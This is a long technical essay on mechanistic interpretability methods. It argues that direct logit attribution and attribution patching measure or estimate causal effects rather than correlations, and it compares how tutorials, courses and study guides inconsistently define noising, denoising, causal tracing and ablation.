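Freezing the scale s is a simplification, because a real deletion also changes it. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, the scale shrank on about 91% of those tokens. When they set the output to zero, the scale shrank on all of them. The score is therefore exact if the scale is held fixed during the deletion, but only approximate for an ordinary deletion.

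Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, used an exact sum of this kind on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, counting individual MLP neurons and attention channels as components. In that model, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction. Oskin also tested components by intervention. Removing 13 changed the answer, whereas removing 13 at random did not. Keeping only eight at the final position, and setting every other component there to zero, still produced the same token. Eight random components did so on none of the 115 predictions tested. The three counts differ because they measure different things, but the interventions confirm that the sum identifies components that affect the prediction.

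Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total in its favour. Researchers who ignore the signs of contributions and rank components by absolute size would count thousands of components as part of the answer, although most of their contributions cancel.

### A contribution of 2.0 and a loss of 0.6

Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and backup heads respond when it is missing.

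| State of the model | From the head | From everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Head deleted, everything else held fixed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Head deleted, later components free to respond | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The direct effect, which is the attribution score, is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6. The backups account for the difference of 1.4. Measured values for the strongest name mover in the TransformerLens notebook showed the same pattern.

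Both numbers measure causal effects because each compares the normal run with a state in which the head's output has been deleted. An experimenter could create the state in the second row by deleting the head's output and pasting in the saved outputs of all later components. If the scale were also held fixed, the logit difference would be 1.5, matching the arithmetic.

The head adds 2.0 in the normal run, but the ablation result of 0.6 is a better measure of how much the model would lose without it. A student who had learned that attribution is correlational would probably misread the ablation as showing that the 2.0 was mostly spurious.

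Notation can easily blur the two effects. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits the logits into a direct part W·a and an indirect part W·R(a), where a is the head's output, R(a) is what the later computation adds, and W converts both to logits. The split is correct, but W·R(a) also includes what the later layers would have added without the head. The indirect effect of deletion is W·R(a) − W·R(0), which in the example is 1.5 − 2.9 = −1.4.

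McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because deleting a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. They found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They describe two mechanisms that could make the total effect of deleting a component zero even though its direct effect is not. In the first, a later component always subtracts what the earlier one wrote. In the second, a later component writes nothing unless the earlier one is deleted, then replaces it. Ablation gives the same result in both cases, so to tell them apart the researcher also has to look at what the later components contribute in the normal run.

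Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found the first mechanism in a small four-layer model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer together removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written. Most of this removal stopped when the researchers prevented the later heads from reading the earlier head's output.

They then chose prompts on which direct logit attribution would mislead. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head a substantial score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed about the same when they fed the head 300 unrelated pieces of text. The head's output is much the same whatever the prompt, and it happens to favour "bottom".

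Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to the prediction. More precisely, it contributes nothing specific to the prompt. Deleting its output while holding everything else fixed would still remove an amount equal to its score. Swapping in its output from another prompt would change almost nothing, because the two outputs have nearly equal scores. A student who wants to know whether the head uses the word "cupboard" needs to make this swap. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing varied prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which would reveal both the constant output and the erasure.

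### Attribution patching and its errors

Attribution patching estimates a total effect. Nanda treats the output score M as a function of one activation a in the corrupted run, with the later layers recomputing as a changes. A straight-line approximation at the corrupted value gives:

M(clean a) − M(corrupted a) ≈ (clean a − corrupted a) × gradient of M at corrupted a

If the activation is a list of numbers, the experimenter multiplies entry by entry and adds up the results. One run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients are enough to estimate the effect of every component. Nanda calculates that patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation.

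The straight line can be badly wrong. Suppose the score is tanh(3a), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens. Suppose also that a is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The score's gradient is 3 / cosh²(3a).

| Method | Estimated change from corrupted to clean |
|---|---|
| Running the patch | tanh(3) − tanh(0) = 0.995 |
| Gradient from the corrupted run | (1 − 0) × 3 = 3.0 |
| Gradient from the clean run | (1 − 0) × 0.03 = 0.03 |

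The first estimate is three times too large because the steep part of the curve does not continue. The second is about a thirtieth of the true value because the curve is almost flat at the clean value. A student who ranked components by the second estimate would probably discard this component. Despite these large errors, both are estimates of the effect of an intervention. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 1, as integrated gradients does, would give 0.995.

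Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that false negatives of this kind occur in practice, especially in attention. A head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token is on the flat part of the curve, so the gradient is close to zero even if a patch would move its attention elsewhere. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line approximation only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

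Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives caused by cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, its total effect is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect turns −0.90 into −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01. To disrupt the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

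Even with both remedies, Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only as a filter. They rank the components and then run real patches on the highest-scoring ones, which exposes false positives. This doesn't find important components that the ranking missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

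Errors in the best-scoring components are still common. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across five models for each task, the error was 15% to 22% on the IOI task and 42% to 69% on factual recall. Part of this gap may come from how the prompts were corrupted, since the IOI prompts swapped names while the factual prompts contained a random token, which is an unnatural replacement.

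Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little to the curvature of the patched component itself. They added a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the direction of the patch. On GPT-2's IOI task, this reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%.

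The tanh example shows why one step may not be enough. The curve has no curvature at a = 0, so the second-order term is zero there and the estimate stays at 3.0. Five steps bring it to 1.02. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate, so it would also be zero at that point and would not flag the error. They provide a separate error bound for such cases. In their tests on Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

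These errors can cause attribution patching to miss a head that belongs in a circuit. In GPT-2, one of the previous token heads in the IOI circuit (Zhang and Wang label it a duplicate token head) had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors for a given component tend to have the same sign on different prompts, so averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily cancel them. Because the errors recur, the researchers could estimate them by running exact patches on a few prompts. They then added each component's average error to its estimates for other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in components'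 average effects by 75% to 79%. The researchers caution that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee that the components work together as a circuit.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph relies on a substitute for part of the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers using features that people can interpret more easily than neurons. For a chosen prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their observed values. One feature's influence on another is then linear, and the graph can show it as an arrow with a definite strength. The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI builds these graphs by computing the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. It also includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed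 to reproduce.

The arrows represent causal effects in the substitute model, with its attention patterns fixed. These effects may not hold in the original model, where changing a feature can also change where later heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns too. To check an arrow, researchers can use the software to set features to new values and observe the model's output.

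The names of the features rest on a different kind of evidence. Researchers usually name a feature after the text it is active on, and Joshi and colleagues classify such descriptions as associational. A graph can therefore give the right strength for an arrow between two features whose names are wrong. "Correlational" is a fair warning about the names, but a student who applies it to the whole graph will miss this difference between the names and the arrows.

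### The case for the slogan

A teacher could defend "attribution is correlational" by arguing that the calculation never intervenes on the model, that it misses causes further upstream, and that a score on one prompt may not apply to others. The teacher could add that the slogan leads students to run an intervention before they announce a finding, which is good practice even if the wording is loose. Joshi and colleagues lend the first argument some support when they write that without targeted interventions, researchers can establish only that a feature and a concept are correlated.

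Direct logit attribution calculates the effect of one intervention exactly, and attribution patching approximates the effect of another, though neither changes the model's activations. Scientists usually need experiments because they don't know how a system works, and an observed pattern could have several causes. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know a neural network's complete causal model, down to the individual parameters, so they can calculate the results of some interventions without running them. Joshi and colleagues' warning applies to the link between a feature and a human concept, which nobody can determine from the weights.

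A direct logit attribution score supports a narrow counterfactual claim, on the third rung of Pearl's ladder. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual has to specify what stays fixed, and here that is every other component's output and the final scale. Under those conditions, deleting this output would have lowered the logit difference by 2.0 on this prompt. As with most ablations, the model never enters such a state by itself. This limits what the score explains but doesn't make it a correlation.

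The argument about upstream causes is right about direct logit attribution, which leaves out effects that pass through other components. For example, much of the S-inhibition heads' influence on the answer passes through the name movers. Components at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the final logits, because their information has to pass through an attention head first. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects although those layers had almost no direct effect. A list of direct effects is therefore incomplete, but everything on it is still causal. Attribution patching does include indirect effects, since its gradients pass back through the later layers, though it underestimated one upstream component, the previous token head that it ranked 27th.

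Scores from one prompt often fail to generalise, as with the constant head that Janiak and colleagues found. But this is equally true of activation patching on one prompt, which nobody calls correlational. Joshi and colleagues list the two problems in separate rows of their table of common gaps. One row covers "correlation to causation", and the other covers extending a local sensitivity to a global role, which includes attributions that depend on the input. Using more prompts addresses the second problem but doesn't correct a biased estimate, as the recurring errors in attribution patching show.

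The advice to follow up with an intervention is sound, and most of the research on attribution patching repeats it. Nanda, for example, suggests checking the highest scores with real patches. For input attribution, Bau Lab suggests changing a high-scoring "France" to "Italy" and seeing whether the answer becomes "Rome". But the slogan is wrong about the reason for checking. A student who expects to find a spurious correlation will treat a small ablation effect as a refutation, instead of investigating whether later components responded to the ablation or the linear estimate failed.

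### A rule that keeps the useful part

A short replacement could read, "Probes are correlational, but attribution calculates or estimates a causal effect. An attribution result should state which effect and on which prompts, and a claim that the model depends on a component needs an intervention first." For direct logit attribution, the effect is the direct effect of deleting a component with the final scale frozen. For attribution patching, it is a first-order estimate of the total effect of a patch. The student should also say which run supplied the gradient, since that choice changed the estimate from 3.0 to 0.03 in the tanh example.

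The rule is longer than the slogan and harder to remember, but students can use it to explain why two measurements give different results. In the backup-heads example, a student could report that the head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference on these prompts, but that deleting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.6 because later heads make up the other 1.4.

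## How teaching texts state the two rules, compared

A student who looks up either rule can get different answers from different texts, and sometimes from two paragraphs of the same text. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines patching and attribution for newcomers, and the TransformerLens practice notebook demonstrates both. Northeastern University teaches them in week 5 of its course. An online book includes two chapters by Tsugrii, the one on patching quoted earlier and *Attribution* (2025), and a list of errors to avoid, *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes*.

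The study site arena-in-12-weeks, which accompanies the ARENA exercises, has two pages on the IOI circuit, *The IOI circuit & activation patching* and *Finding circuits in language models*. The second supplied the earlier pair of example prompts. *See the circuit, then prove it* is an unofficial guide to ARENA's exercises on induction heads.

The sample is hand-picked, and several of the texts share an author or website, so it can show which disagreements exist but not how common they are. Online pages change, so the table gives the date of each text's wording where there is one.

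| Text | Date | On patching | On attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, glossary | 21 May 2026 | A clean value that corrects the corrupted run "was important" | Measures a "direct contribution"; finds the end of a circuit |
| TransformerLens, notebook | Undated | Copying in clean values helps to "localise which activations matter" | Covers only "the very end of the circuit" |
| Northeastern University, week 5 | Undated | Noise patching tests necessity; clean patching tests sufficiency | Gradient attribution "estimates causal importance" |
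| Tsugrii, patching chapter | 5 January 2025 | Noising tests necessity; denoising tests sufficiency, but in some passages necessity | "Correlational" |
| Tsugrii, attribution chapter | 5 January 2025 | High recovery makes a component "causally necessary" | "Attribution shows correlation, not causation" |
| *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* | Undated | A component can be sufficient without being necessary | "Attribution measures correlation, not causation" |
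| arena-in-12-weeks, July page | 9 July 2026 | A restoring activation is "sufficient"; one whose corruption breaks the behaviour is "necessary" | "Useful but correlational" |
| arena-in-12-weeks, September page | 8 September 2026 | Noising tests necessity and denoising sufficiency, but neither is a formal proof | "It shows association, not cause" |
| *See the circuit, then prove it* | Undated | Ablation gives "causal support" | A positive score means that the component "helps the right answer" |

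The texts that state the patching rule in full agree that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency. They disagree more openly about attribution. Most of the confusion arises because writers use one name for different experiments, omit a condition needed for accuracy, or contradict themselves.

### One name for different experiments

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022, in a study of factual recall that researchers call ROME. In Nanda's glossary, the term means keeping the prompt the same, adding noise to the model's encoding of certain tokens, and then restoring clean activations. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", the experimenter adds noise to the tower's name and leaves "is in" alone. The TransformerLens notebook presents patching between two matched prompts as the technique that ROME called causal tracing, though it later explains that ROME used noise. Nanda's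 later post on attribution patching uses the term more broadly, for any patch that copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, regardless of how the experimenter corrupted it.

Using noise instead of a matched prompt can change which components an experiment finds. Noise on "Eiffel Tower" removes the information that the sentence concerns a famous landmark, a tourist site or something associated with a city. The matched prompt "The Colosseum is in" keeps that information and changes only the landmark, so a component that detects landmarks could appear in the noise experiment but not in the matched one. Two students who both "used causal tracing" could therefore correctly report different components. Nanda describes this trade-off in the glossary and apologises that people use "causal tracing" and "activation patching" interchangeably.

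The later post changed other terms too:

| Term | Nanda's glossary | Nanda's later post |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying a clean value into the corrupted run | Copying a value in either direction |
| Causal tracing | The same restoration, after adding noise to some tokens | Copying any clean value into the corrupted run |
| Resample ablation | Using the value from a randomly chosen input | Copying a corrupted value into the clean run |

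A reader told Nanda that the glossary's definitions of these three terms seemed out of date compared with the post. The glossary still had the older definitions on 21 May 2026. The post wasn't fully consistent either. Nanda warned that it often used "activation patching" where "causal tracing" would have been better, because he chose the terms after writing it. Heimersheim and Nanda later used "activation patching" for both directions and called them denoising and noising. A student who reads all three texts will therefore see the same experiment called activation patching, causal tracing and denoising.

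Using arrows instead of names doesn't remove the ambiguity, because writers use arrows in opposite ways. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a "clean → corrupt" patch, while Tsugrii heads the section on it "Denoising (Corrupted → Clean)". Both notations make sense. Heimersheim and Nanda's arrow follows the copied activation from source to destination, while Tsugrii's follows the model's behaviour, which starts out corrupted and should become clean. Tsugrii's chapter also has a diagram of the same experiment in which the arrow marked "copy" runs from the clean run to the patched one, so the chapter uses both conventions.

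This could lead a student to reverse the logic of the gates. Nanda's later post explains that a clean-to-corrupted patch doesn't reveal the inputs of an AND gate, which is correct for denoising. In the headings of Tsugrii's book, however, "Clean → Corrupted" means noising, which does reveal them. A student who learned the arrows from the book and the logic from the post would conclude that noising misses the inputs of AND gates, then use denoising to look for them and find none. The longer phrase "copy the clean value into the corrupted run" is unambiguous.

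Northeastern University uses "noise" for a different experiment. Its "noise patching", which the page's heading also calls "ablation", replaces an activation with random noise or zeros to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda's noising is a more specific test because the replacement comes from a matched prompt. For example, a component that signals only that the answer should be a city does the same thing for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". Noising it with the Germany prompt would have no effect, but random noise could ruin the answer. The component could therefore count as necessary in Northeastern's test but not in Heimersheim and Nanda's, although both texts say that their test measures necessity.

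The same Northeastern page then covers ROME's causal tracing, where noise instead creates the corrupted baseline and the test is to restore clean activations one at a time. By the page's definitions, this restoration is clean patching and tests sufficiency. The page doesn't contradict itself, but a student who remembers that "noise" goes with necessity could easily misclassify the experiment.

The texts also differ on where to add the noise. Northeastern's page says to add it to all the token embeddings, while Nanda's glossary and the TransformerLens notebook both add it only to the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". In Northeastern's example, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", noise on every token also obscures the words that show the answer should be a city. Restoring the tower's name in an early layer might then fail to bring back "Seattle", because those words would still be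 obscured. A student who followed these instructions could fail to reproduce ROME's result and not know why.

Even the word "patching" has different meanings across these texts. In Nanda's glossary and the TransformerLens notebook, it means copying clean values into a corrupted run. The sample code in *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* patches a head from the corrupted input and checks whether the clean score falls, which is noising. A reader of the notebook would take "patching confirmed that the head matters" to mean that the head is sufficient, while a reader who had copied the code would take it to mean that the head is necessary.

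### Qualifiers that go missing

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the output. The TransformerLens notebook states this limit only after the attribution results, at the start of the section on activation patching. The attribution sections make two much stronger claims, that only attention layers matter and that only a few heads really matter. The notebook names four heads, two that help the correct answer and two that hurt it, all in layers 9 to 11.

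Both statements are true only of direct effects. Later in the notebook, patching each head in turn reveals six other important heads, three in layers 7 and 8 and three in earlier layers. Patching also shows a large effect for the first MLP layer, although according to the notebook, this layer probably matters to almost any task. A student who stops halfway through the notebook would miss the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that pass this information on.

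Nanda's glossary states the condition alongside the method. The entry on direct logit attribution explains that the method identifies the end of a circuit, and the entry on activation patching repeats the contrast between the two methods. *See the circuit, then prove it* states the condition in one line, noting that a component with a weak score can still matter through later heads.

The glossary box on arena-in-12-weeks's September page gives a different warning. It defines direct logit attribution as measuring how much each component's direct write "changes the logit", then adds, "It shows association, not cause." The two sentences conflict, because a write that changes the logit is a cause of the logit's value. The page's main text more accurately explains that attribution measures only direct writes, so a head in layer 7 or 8 could carry the signal about the repeated name and still look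 weak.

These warnings protect students from different mistakes. Students who read "only direct effects" learn that a component with a low score may be important, while those who read "only association" learn that a component with a high score may not be doing anything. On the IOI task, a student who remembered only the glossary box would be suspicious of the name movers, which do write the answer, and would have no reason to look for the S-inhibition heads, which score low.

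Tsugrii's attribution chapter leaves out another condition. Its formula skips the final rescaling, although the split into contributions is exact only if the scale stays fixed. TransformerLens explains the approximation and gives a way to judge its size. Removing the strongest name mover in the notebook gives an average ratio of old scale to new of 1.042 over eight prompts, so every remaining contribution grows by about 4%. The error is small here, but a student working from the book's formula wouldn't know to check for it.

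The companion site's two IOI pages differ in how much they claim for patching. According to the July page from arena-in-12-weeks, an activation that restores the behaviour is "sufficient to carry the task signal past the corruption", and one whose corruption breaks the behaviour "is necessary". Only the sufficiency claim is qualified, by its mention of the corruption. The September page describes the same results more cautiously and adds that they are "not formal proofs of sufficiency or necessity".

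The July page belongs to week 9 of the course and the September page to week 5, so someone probably reorganised and rewrote the material in between. A change in the site's definition of ablation also suggests a rewrite. On 11 July, arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* defined it as "removing or zeroing" a component, while the September page has "removing or replacing". The newer wording is better because it covers mean ablation.

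According to the September page, patching can't prove necessity or sufficiency because redundant components may compensate. This is only partly right. Compensation is a good reason to distrust a noising patch that has no effect, since a backup may have hidden the damage. It isn't a reason to doubt a noising patch that breaks the behaviour or a denoising patch that restores it. Elsewhere, the page gives better reasons for caution about successful patches. The result is specific to the chosen prompts and metric, and the patch may create an unusual combination of activations. The page's assignment has students report the site, prompts, metric and direction of their patch, which supplies most of what the glossary box leaves out.

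The texts also set different standards of proof. The July page promises to "prove a circuit does the job by editing activations". *See the circuit, then prove it* treats ablation as causal support but requires students to analyse the model's weights to establish a mechanism. Nanda's glossary likewise treats reverse-engineering the weights as the gold standard and interventions as somewhat less rigorous, though easier to apply to large models. A student following the July page could therefore present a patching result as proof to a reader who expects an analysis of the weights.

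A single word in a teaching text can remove a condition from a rule. A page from Northeastern University recommends patching in clean activations one component at a time and averaging the effects over many examples, and calls this a framework for "finding all causally important components". But patching this way misses both inputs of an AND gate, so it doesn't find all of them. Another Northeastern page tells students to "use patching/ablation to test necessity", although the week 5 page distinguishes tests of necessity from tests of sufficiency. A student who denoised a head and then followed the shorter advice would report that the head is necessary when the evidence only shows that it is sufficient.

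Sometimes a text qualifies the rule too narrowly. Nanda's glossary entry on ablation begins with the rule that an activation wasn't important if deleting it changes little. It then warns that ablation may be unreliable in models trained with dropout, and mentions the backup name movers. McGrath and colleagues later found strong compensation in a model trained without dropout, so a student who checked only for dropout could still trust a misleading result. The glossary's entry on the IOI circuit mentions a report of backup heads in GPT-Neo, which was also trained without dropout, but a reader who looked up only "ablation" might miss it.

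### Texts that contradict themselves

Tsugrii's patching chapter contains a correct table of the four possible results of testing a component in both directions. In the table, a component with high recovery under denoising and low degradation under noising is "sufficient but redundant". The chapter's closing list of common confusions, however, describes a component that "fails noising but passes denoising" as necessary.

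Suppose that a component passes the noising test when corrupting it does a lot of damage. A component that fails noising and passes denoising then has low degradation and high recovery, which makes it redundant according to the table but necessary according to the closing list. If "fails noising" instead means that the behaviour fails when the component is noised, the component is necessary, but the rest of the sentence in the list is wrong. It classifies a component that "passes both" as both necessary and sufficient, but a component isn't necessary if the behaviour survives noising it. Changing "necessary" to "sufficient" in the first half of the sentence would fix it.

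The chapter repeats this mistake in several other places, connecting denoising with necessity. It describes copying clean activations into the corrupted run and concludes that a component that restores the output carries "information necessary for the behavior". In the sections on patching heads and features, the patching runs in the same direction and is presented as a test of whether the head or feature is "causally necessary". The correct rule appears only after these passages, so a student who read the chapter in order would meet the wrong version several times first.

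The chapter also states that patching showed 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to be necessary for the IOI task, and that the other 118 can be corrupted without affecting it. In the original study, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The 13% drop shows that the other heads had some effect, and the test doesn't show that each of the 26 is necessary.

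The chapter also gives conflicting rules for components with low recovery. According to its guide to recovery scores, a component with a recovery of about 0% is "not causally important". In its table of four results, however, a component with low recovery and high degradation is necessary but not sufficient alone, like each input of an AND gate. The chapter later warns that low recovery doesn't prove a component is unimportant. A student who used only the guide would discard components that the table marks as necessary.

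A smaller mistake is that the chapter calls its recovery measure "logit difference recovery", but the code uses only the target token's logit. The code would count a patch as a recovery if it raised the logits for "Mary" and "John" by the same amount, even though this wouldn't change the model's preference between them.

In the attribution chapter, Tsugrii works through an example with "The capital of France is". The student first ranks components by their direct contribution to "Paris", then patches the highest ones "from corrupted input" and measures how much each patch recovers:

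| Component | Direct contribution | Recovery | Conclusion in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | +2.31 | 78% | Causally necessary |
| Head 7.4 | +1.84 | 65% | Causally important |
| Head 5.2 | +0.92 | 8% | Correlated but redundant |

The example confuses noising with denoising. Patching from the corrupted input copies a corrupted value into the clean run, which is noising. The clean run already shows the behaviour, so there is nothing to recover. If the experiment was instead denoising, 78% recovery is evidence that the MLP layer is largely sufficient, not that it is necessary.

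The conclusion about head 5.2 doesn't follow either. In the patching chapter's table, a redundant component has high recovery, because restoring it is enough even though other components could do the same job. A recovery of 8% fits a component that is irrelevant, or one that is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Low damage under noising would have been a reason to suspect redundancy. The example therefore interprets denoising measurements as if they came from noising.

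*Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes*, from the same book, states the logic correctly. It warns students not to exclude a head from a circuit just because ablating it changes nothing, since the head may be sufficient but have a backup. Its sample code ablates head 5.1, then heads 5.1 and 7.3 together. If only the double ablation changes the output, the code labels 7.3 as the backup for 5.1. But the results would be the same if head 7.3 were essential by itself and head 5.1 irrelevant. To tell these cases apart, the student also needs to ablate head 7.3 alone. If that changes nothing either, the two heads can plausibly replace each other.

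Experts make similar mistakes. In the first version of their guide, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote "denoising" in the OR-gate example, but the result they describe comes from noising. A careful reader can spot the error from the surrounding explanation, but someone who copied only that sentence into their notes would have the rule backwards.

Northeastern's week 5 page has a subtler mismatch, in its definition of the average causal effect. Northeastern University describes this as the effect of changing one variable "while holding others constant", and gives the formula:

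ACE = E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)]

Here X is a component's activation, Y is the output, E is the average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation instead of observing it. Later components can still respond to the change under this formula. If the "others" include those later components, the words describe a direct effect, but the formula gives a total effect. For the head in the earlier example, the words would give 2.0 and the formula would give 0.6.

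The TransformerLens notebook has two errors that the rest of the notebook corrects. It introduces a pair of prompts as identical except for the name of the indirect object, but the word that differs is the subject of the second clause, as the notebook explains a few paragraphs later. It also gives "L5H0" as an induction head after finding "L5H5" by patching. The code confirms L5H5, because it numbers the heads from 0 and plots number 65, which is head 5 in layer 5 (5 × 12 + 5). Printed results make errors like these easy to catch. The notebook also records that a later version of the IOI paper added one backup name mover to the circuit and removed another head.

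### How much of the conflict over attribution is real

Northeastern University's text says that attribution "estimates causal importance", while Tsugrii's book says that it "measures correlation, not causation". These claims are largely about different calculations. Northeastern is describing attribution patching, which estimates a total effect, and Tsugrii is describing direct logit attribution, which measures a direct effect.

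The book's account of attribution patching matches Northeastern's. In the patching chapter, Tsugrii describes it as approximating the effects of patches with gradients, which saves a lot of computation but loses some accuracy. That description gives no reason to call the method correlational. The book's slogans are just ambiguous about which kind of attribution they mean.

The practical advice is also nearly the same. Northeastern's workflow uses gradient attribution to narrow the search and then patches the top candidates. Tsugrii recommends ranking components by attribution and then patching the top ten. The book overstates how much time this saves. It compares two runs for attribution with about 15,000 for patching all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, but the higher figure assumes about 100 runs per component. On a single pair of prompts, patching each component once takes 156 runs, plus one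 run each for the clean and corrupted baselines.

Northeastern's formula could also lead students to misrank components, because it uses the gradient of the loss. If this is the usual training loss, lower is better, so a clean activation that helps the model gets a negative score. For example, a patch expected to reduce the loss by 2 would score −2. A student looking for "high attribution" who ranked components from highest to lowest would put the most helpful ones last. Ranking by absolute size, or using the logit difference instead of the loss, would avoid this.

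The texts disagree about how to classify direct logit attribution, and the book's classification is wrong. The patching chapter states that attribution computes P(Y | X = x), the probability of an output given that a component has a certain value, and places it on the lowest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, which covers associations. But the attribution chapter's method uses a single run, which can't provide that probability. The book also uses causal language in places. The attribution chapter claims to measure how far each component "pushed the prediction" towards a token, and the patching chapter summarises attribution as showing what "did contribute".

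Tsugrii's reasons for the slogan are mostly sound, but they support a different conclusion. The attribution chapter points out that a high score doesn't show whether the model needs the head, whether removing it would change the prediction, or whether other paths carry the same information. These are all limits on what a direct effect reveals about a total effect. *Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes* adds that a high-scoring component may belong to a backup circuit that would activate if the main one failed. This is less convincing, since a backup inactive in the normal run adds little to the output and so should have a low score.

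The wording matters most when patching a component fails to confirm its high attribution score. The attribution chapter's flowchart labels such a component "redundant or correlated", as though these were similar findings. A redundant head may write much of the answer in every normal run, so an explanation of the model that left it out would be wrong. A head that is only correlated would have no effect, so the student could safely ignore it.

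## How rules pass from papers to libraries, courses and mentees

Several of the texts that disagree about patching and attribution teach the same experiment, and some share its code. The best-documented case begins with the 2022 IOI paper. Nanda reproduced part of its analysis in the TransformerLens notebook, Callum McDougall based exercises in the ARENA course on that notebook, and other people then wrote guides for students doing the exercises.

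### From the IOI paper to a study group

Nanda simplified the analysis on purpose. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour on 100,000 sentences, while the notebook uses eight. According to TransformerLens, a careful researcher would try a wider range of prompts, and the code is simple, generic and easy to copy into other projects. *Tutorials*, the library's list of demos, recommends the notebook as probably the best place to start after the main demo. It describes the notebook as less focused on rigour and tells readers to "Steal liberally from this!"

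Readers of the notebook therefore know they are getting a quick version, but people who receive only the copied code may not, because the warnings are in the surrounding text.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety. McDougall, who wrote or assembled much of its interpretability material, prefers to start a set of exercises from existing code. He reproduces the main results in a notebook, writing explanations to himself as he goes, and then turns the notebook into exercises, where anything he got stuck on is likely to become a hint.

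The first part of ARENA's IOI material came from Nanda's notebook, and McDougall reproduced the rest from the paper, including several kinds of path patching. The introductory exercise on path patching uses the simplest kind, from one component straight to the final residual stream. ARENA's version restored some of the rigour the notebook had left out, so teaching material doesn't necessarily get worse each time someone adapts it.

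ARENA still builds exercises from demos. *New ARENA material* announces several exercise sets that take one to two days each, and the one on activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) starts from a demo notebook.

ARENA in 12 weeks adapts the exercises for part-time students who have never trained a neural network. It has no teaching assistants. Students meet in groups of two or three for a few hours each week, and they may read the solutions when they get stuck.

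The ARENA in 12 weeks schedule leaves less time for the harder exercises. In July 2026, its page *The IOI circuit & activation patching* listed logit attribution as core work and path patching as optional. By September, the instructions were to run or skim the attribution code and skip its exercises. Students who do only the required work now learn about attribution mainly from the page's explanation and its glossary box, which describes attribution as an association. They also miss path patching, the main tool in the original IOI study.

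The code on the September page closely resembles Nanda's. It has the same four sentence templates, including one about Dan and Sid, and the function that calculates the logit difference has the same name. The code probably came through ARENA's exercises, though someone could have copied it straight from the notebook.

One comment added to this code is misleading. According to the comment, the function can read the model's prediction at the last position of each prompt because TransformerLens pads shorter prompts on the left. In Nanda's notebook, left padding is a setting the user has to choose, and the function works because every prompt has the same number of tokens. The prompts on the September page also have equal lengths, so its results are unaffected. But if a student added a longer sentence and the library padded on the right, the function would read the predictions at the padding after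 the shorter prompts instead of at their final "to".

People report bugs in ARENA's material through a Slack group. McDougall and his colleagues can then fix the official exercises, but whoever maintains a companion site has to notice the correction and make the same change there.

By January 2026, ARENA had run six times and was about to start a seventh round. Anyone can also study its exercises online, so more people use them than attend. Its graduates have gone on to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and to jobs at organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Some graduates will presumably teach others, so a rule they learned at ARENA can reach people who have never seen the exercises.

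### What mentors know but don't write down

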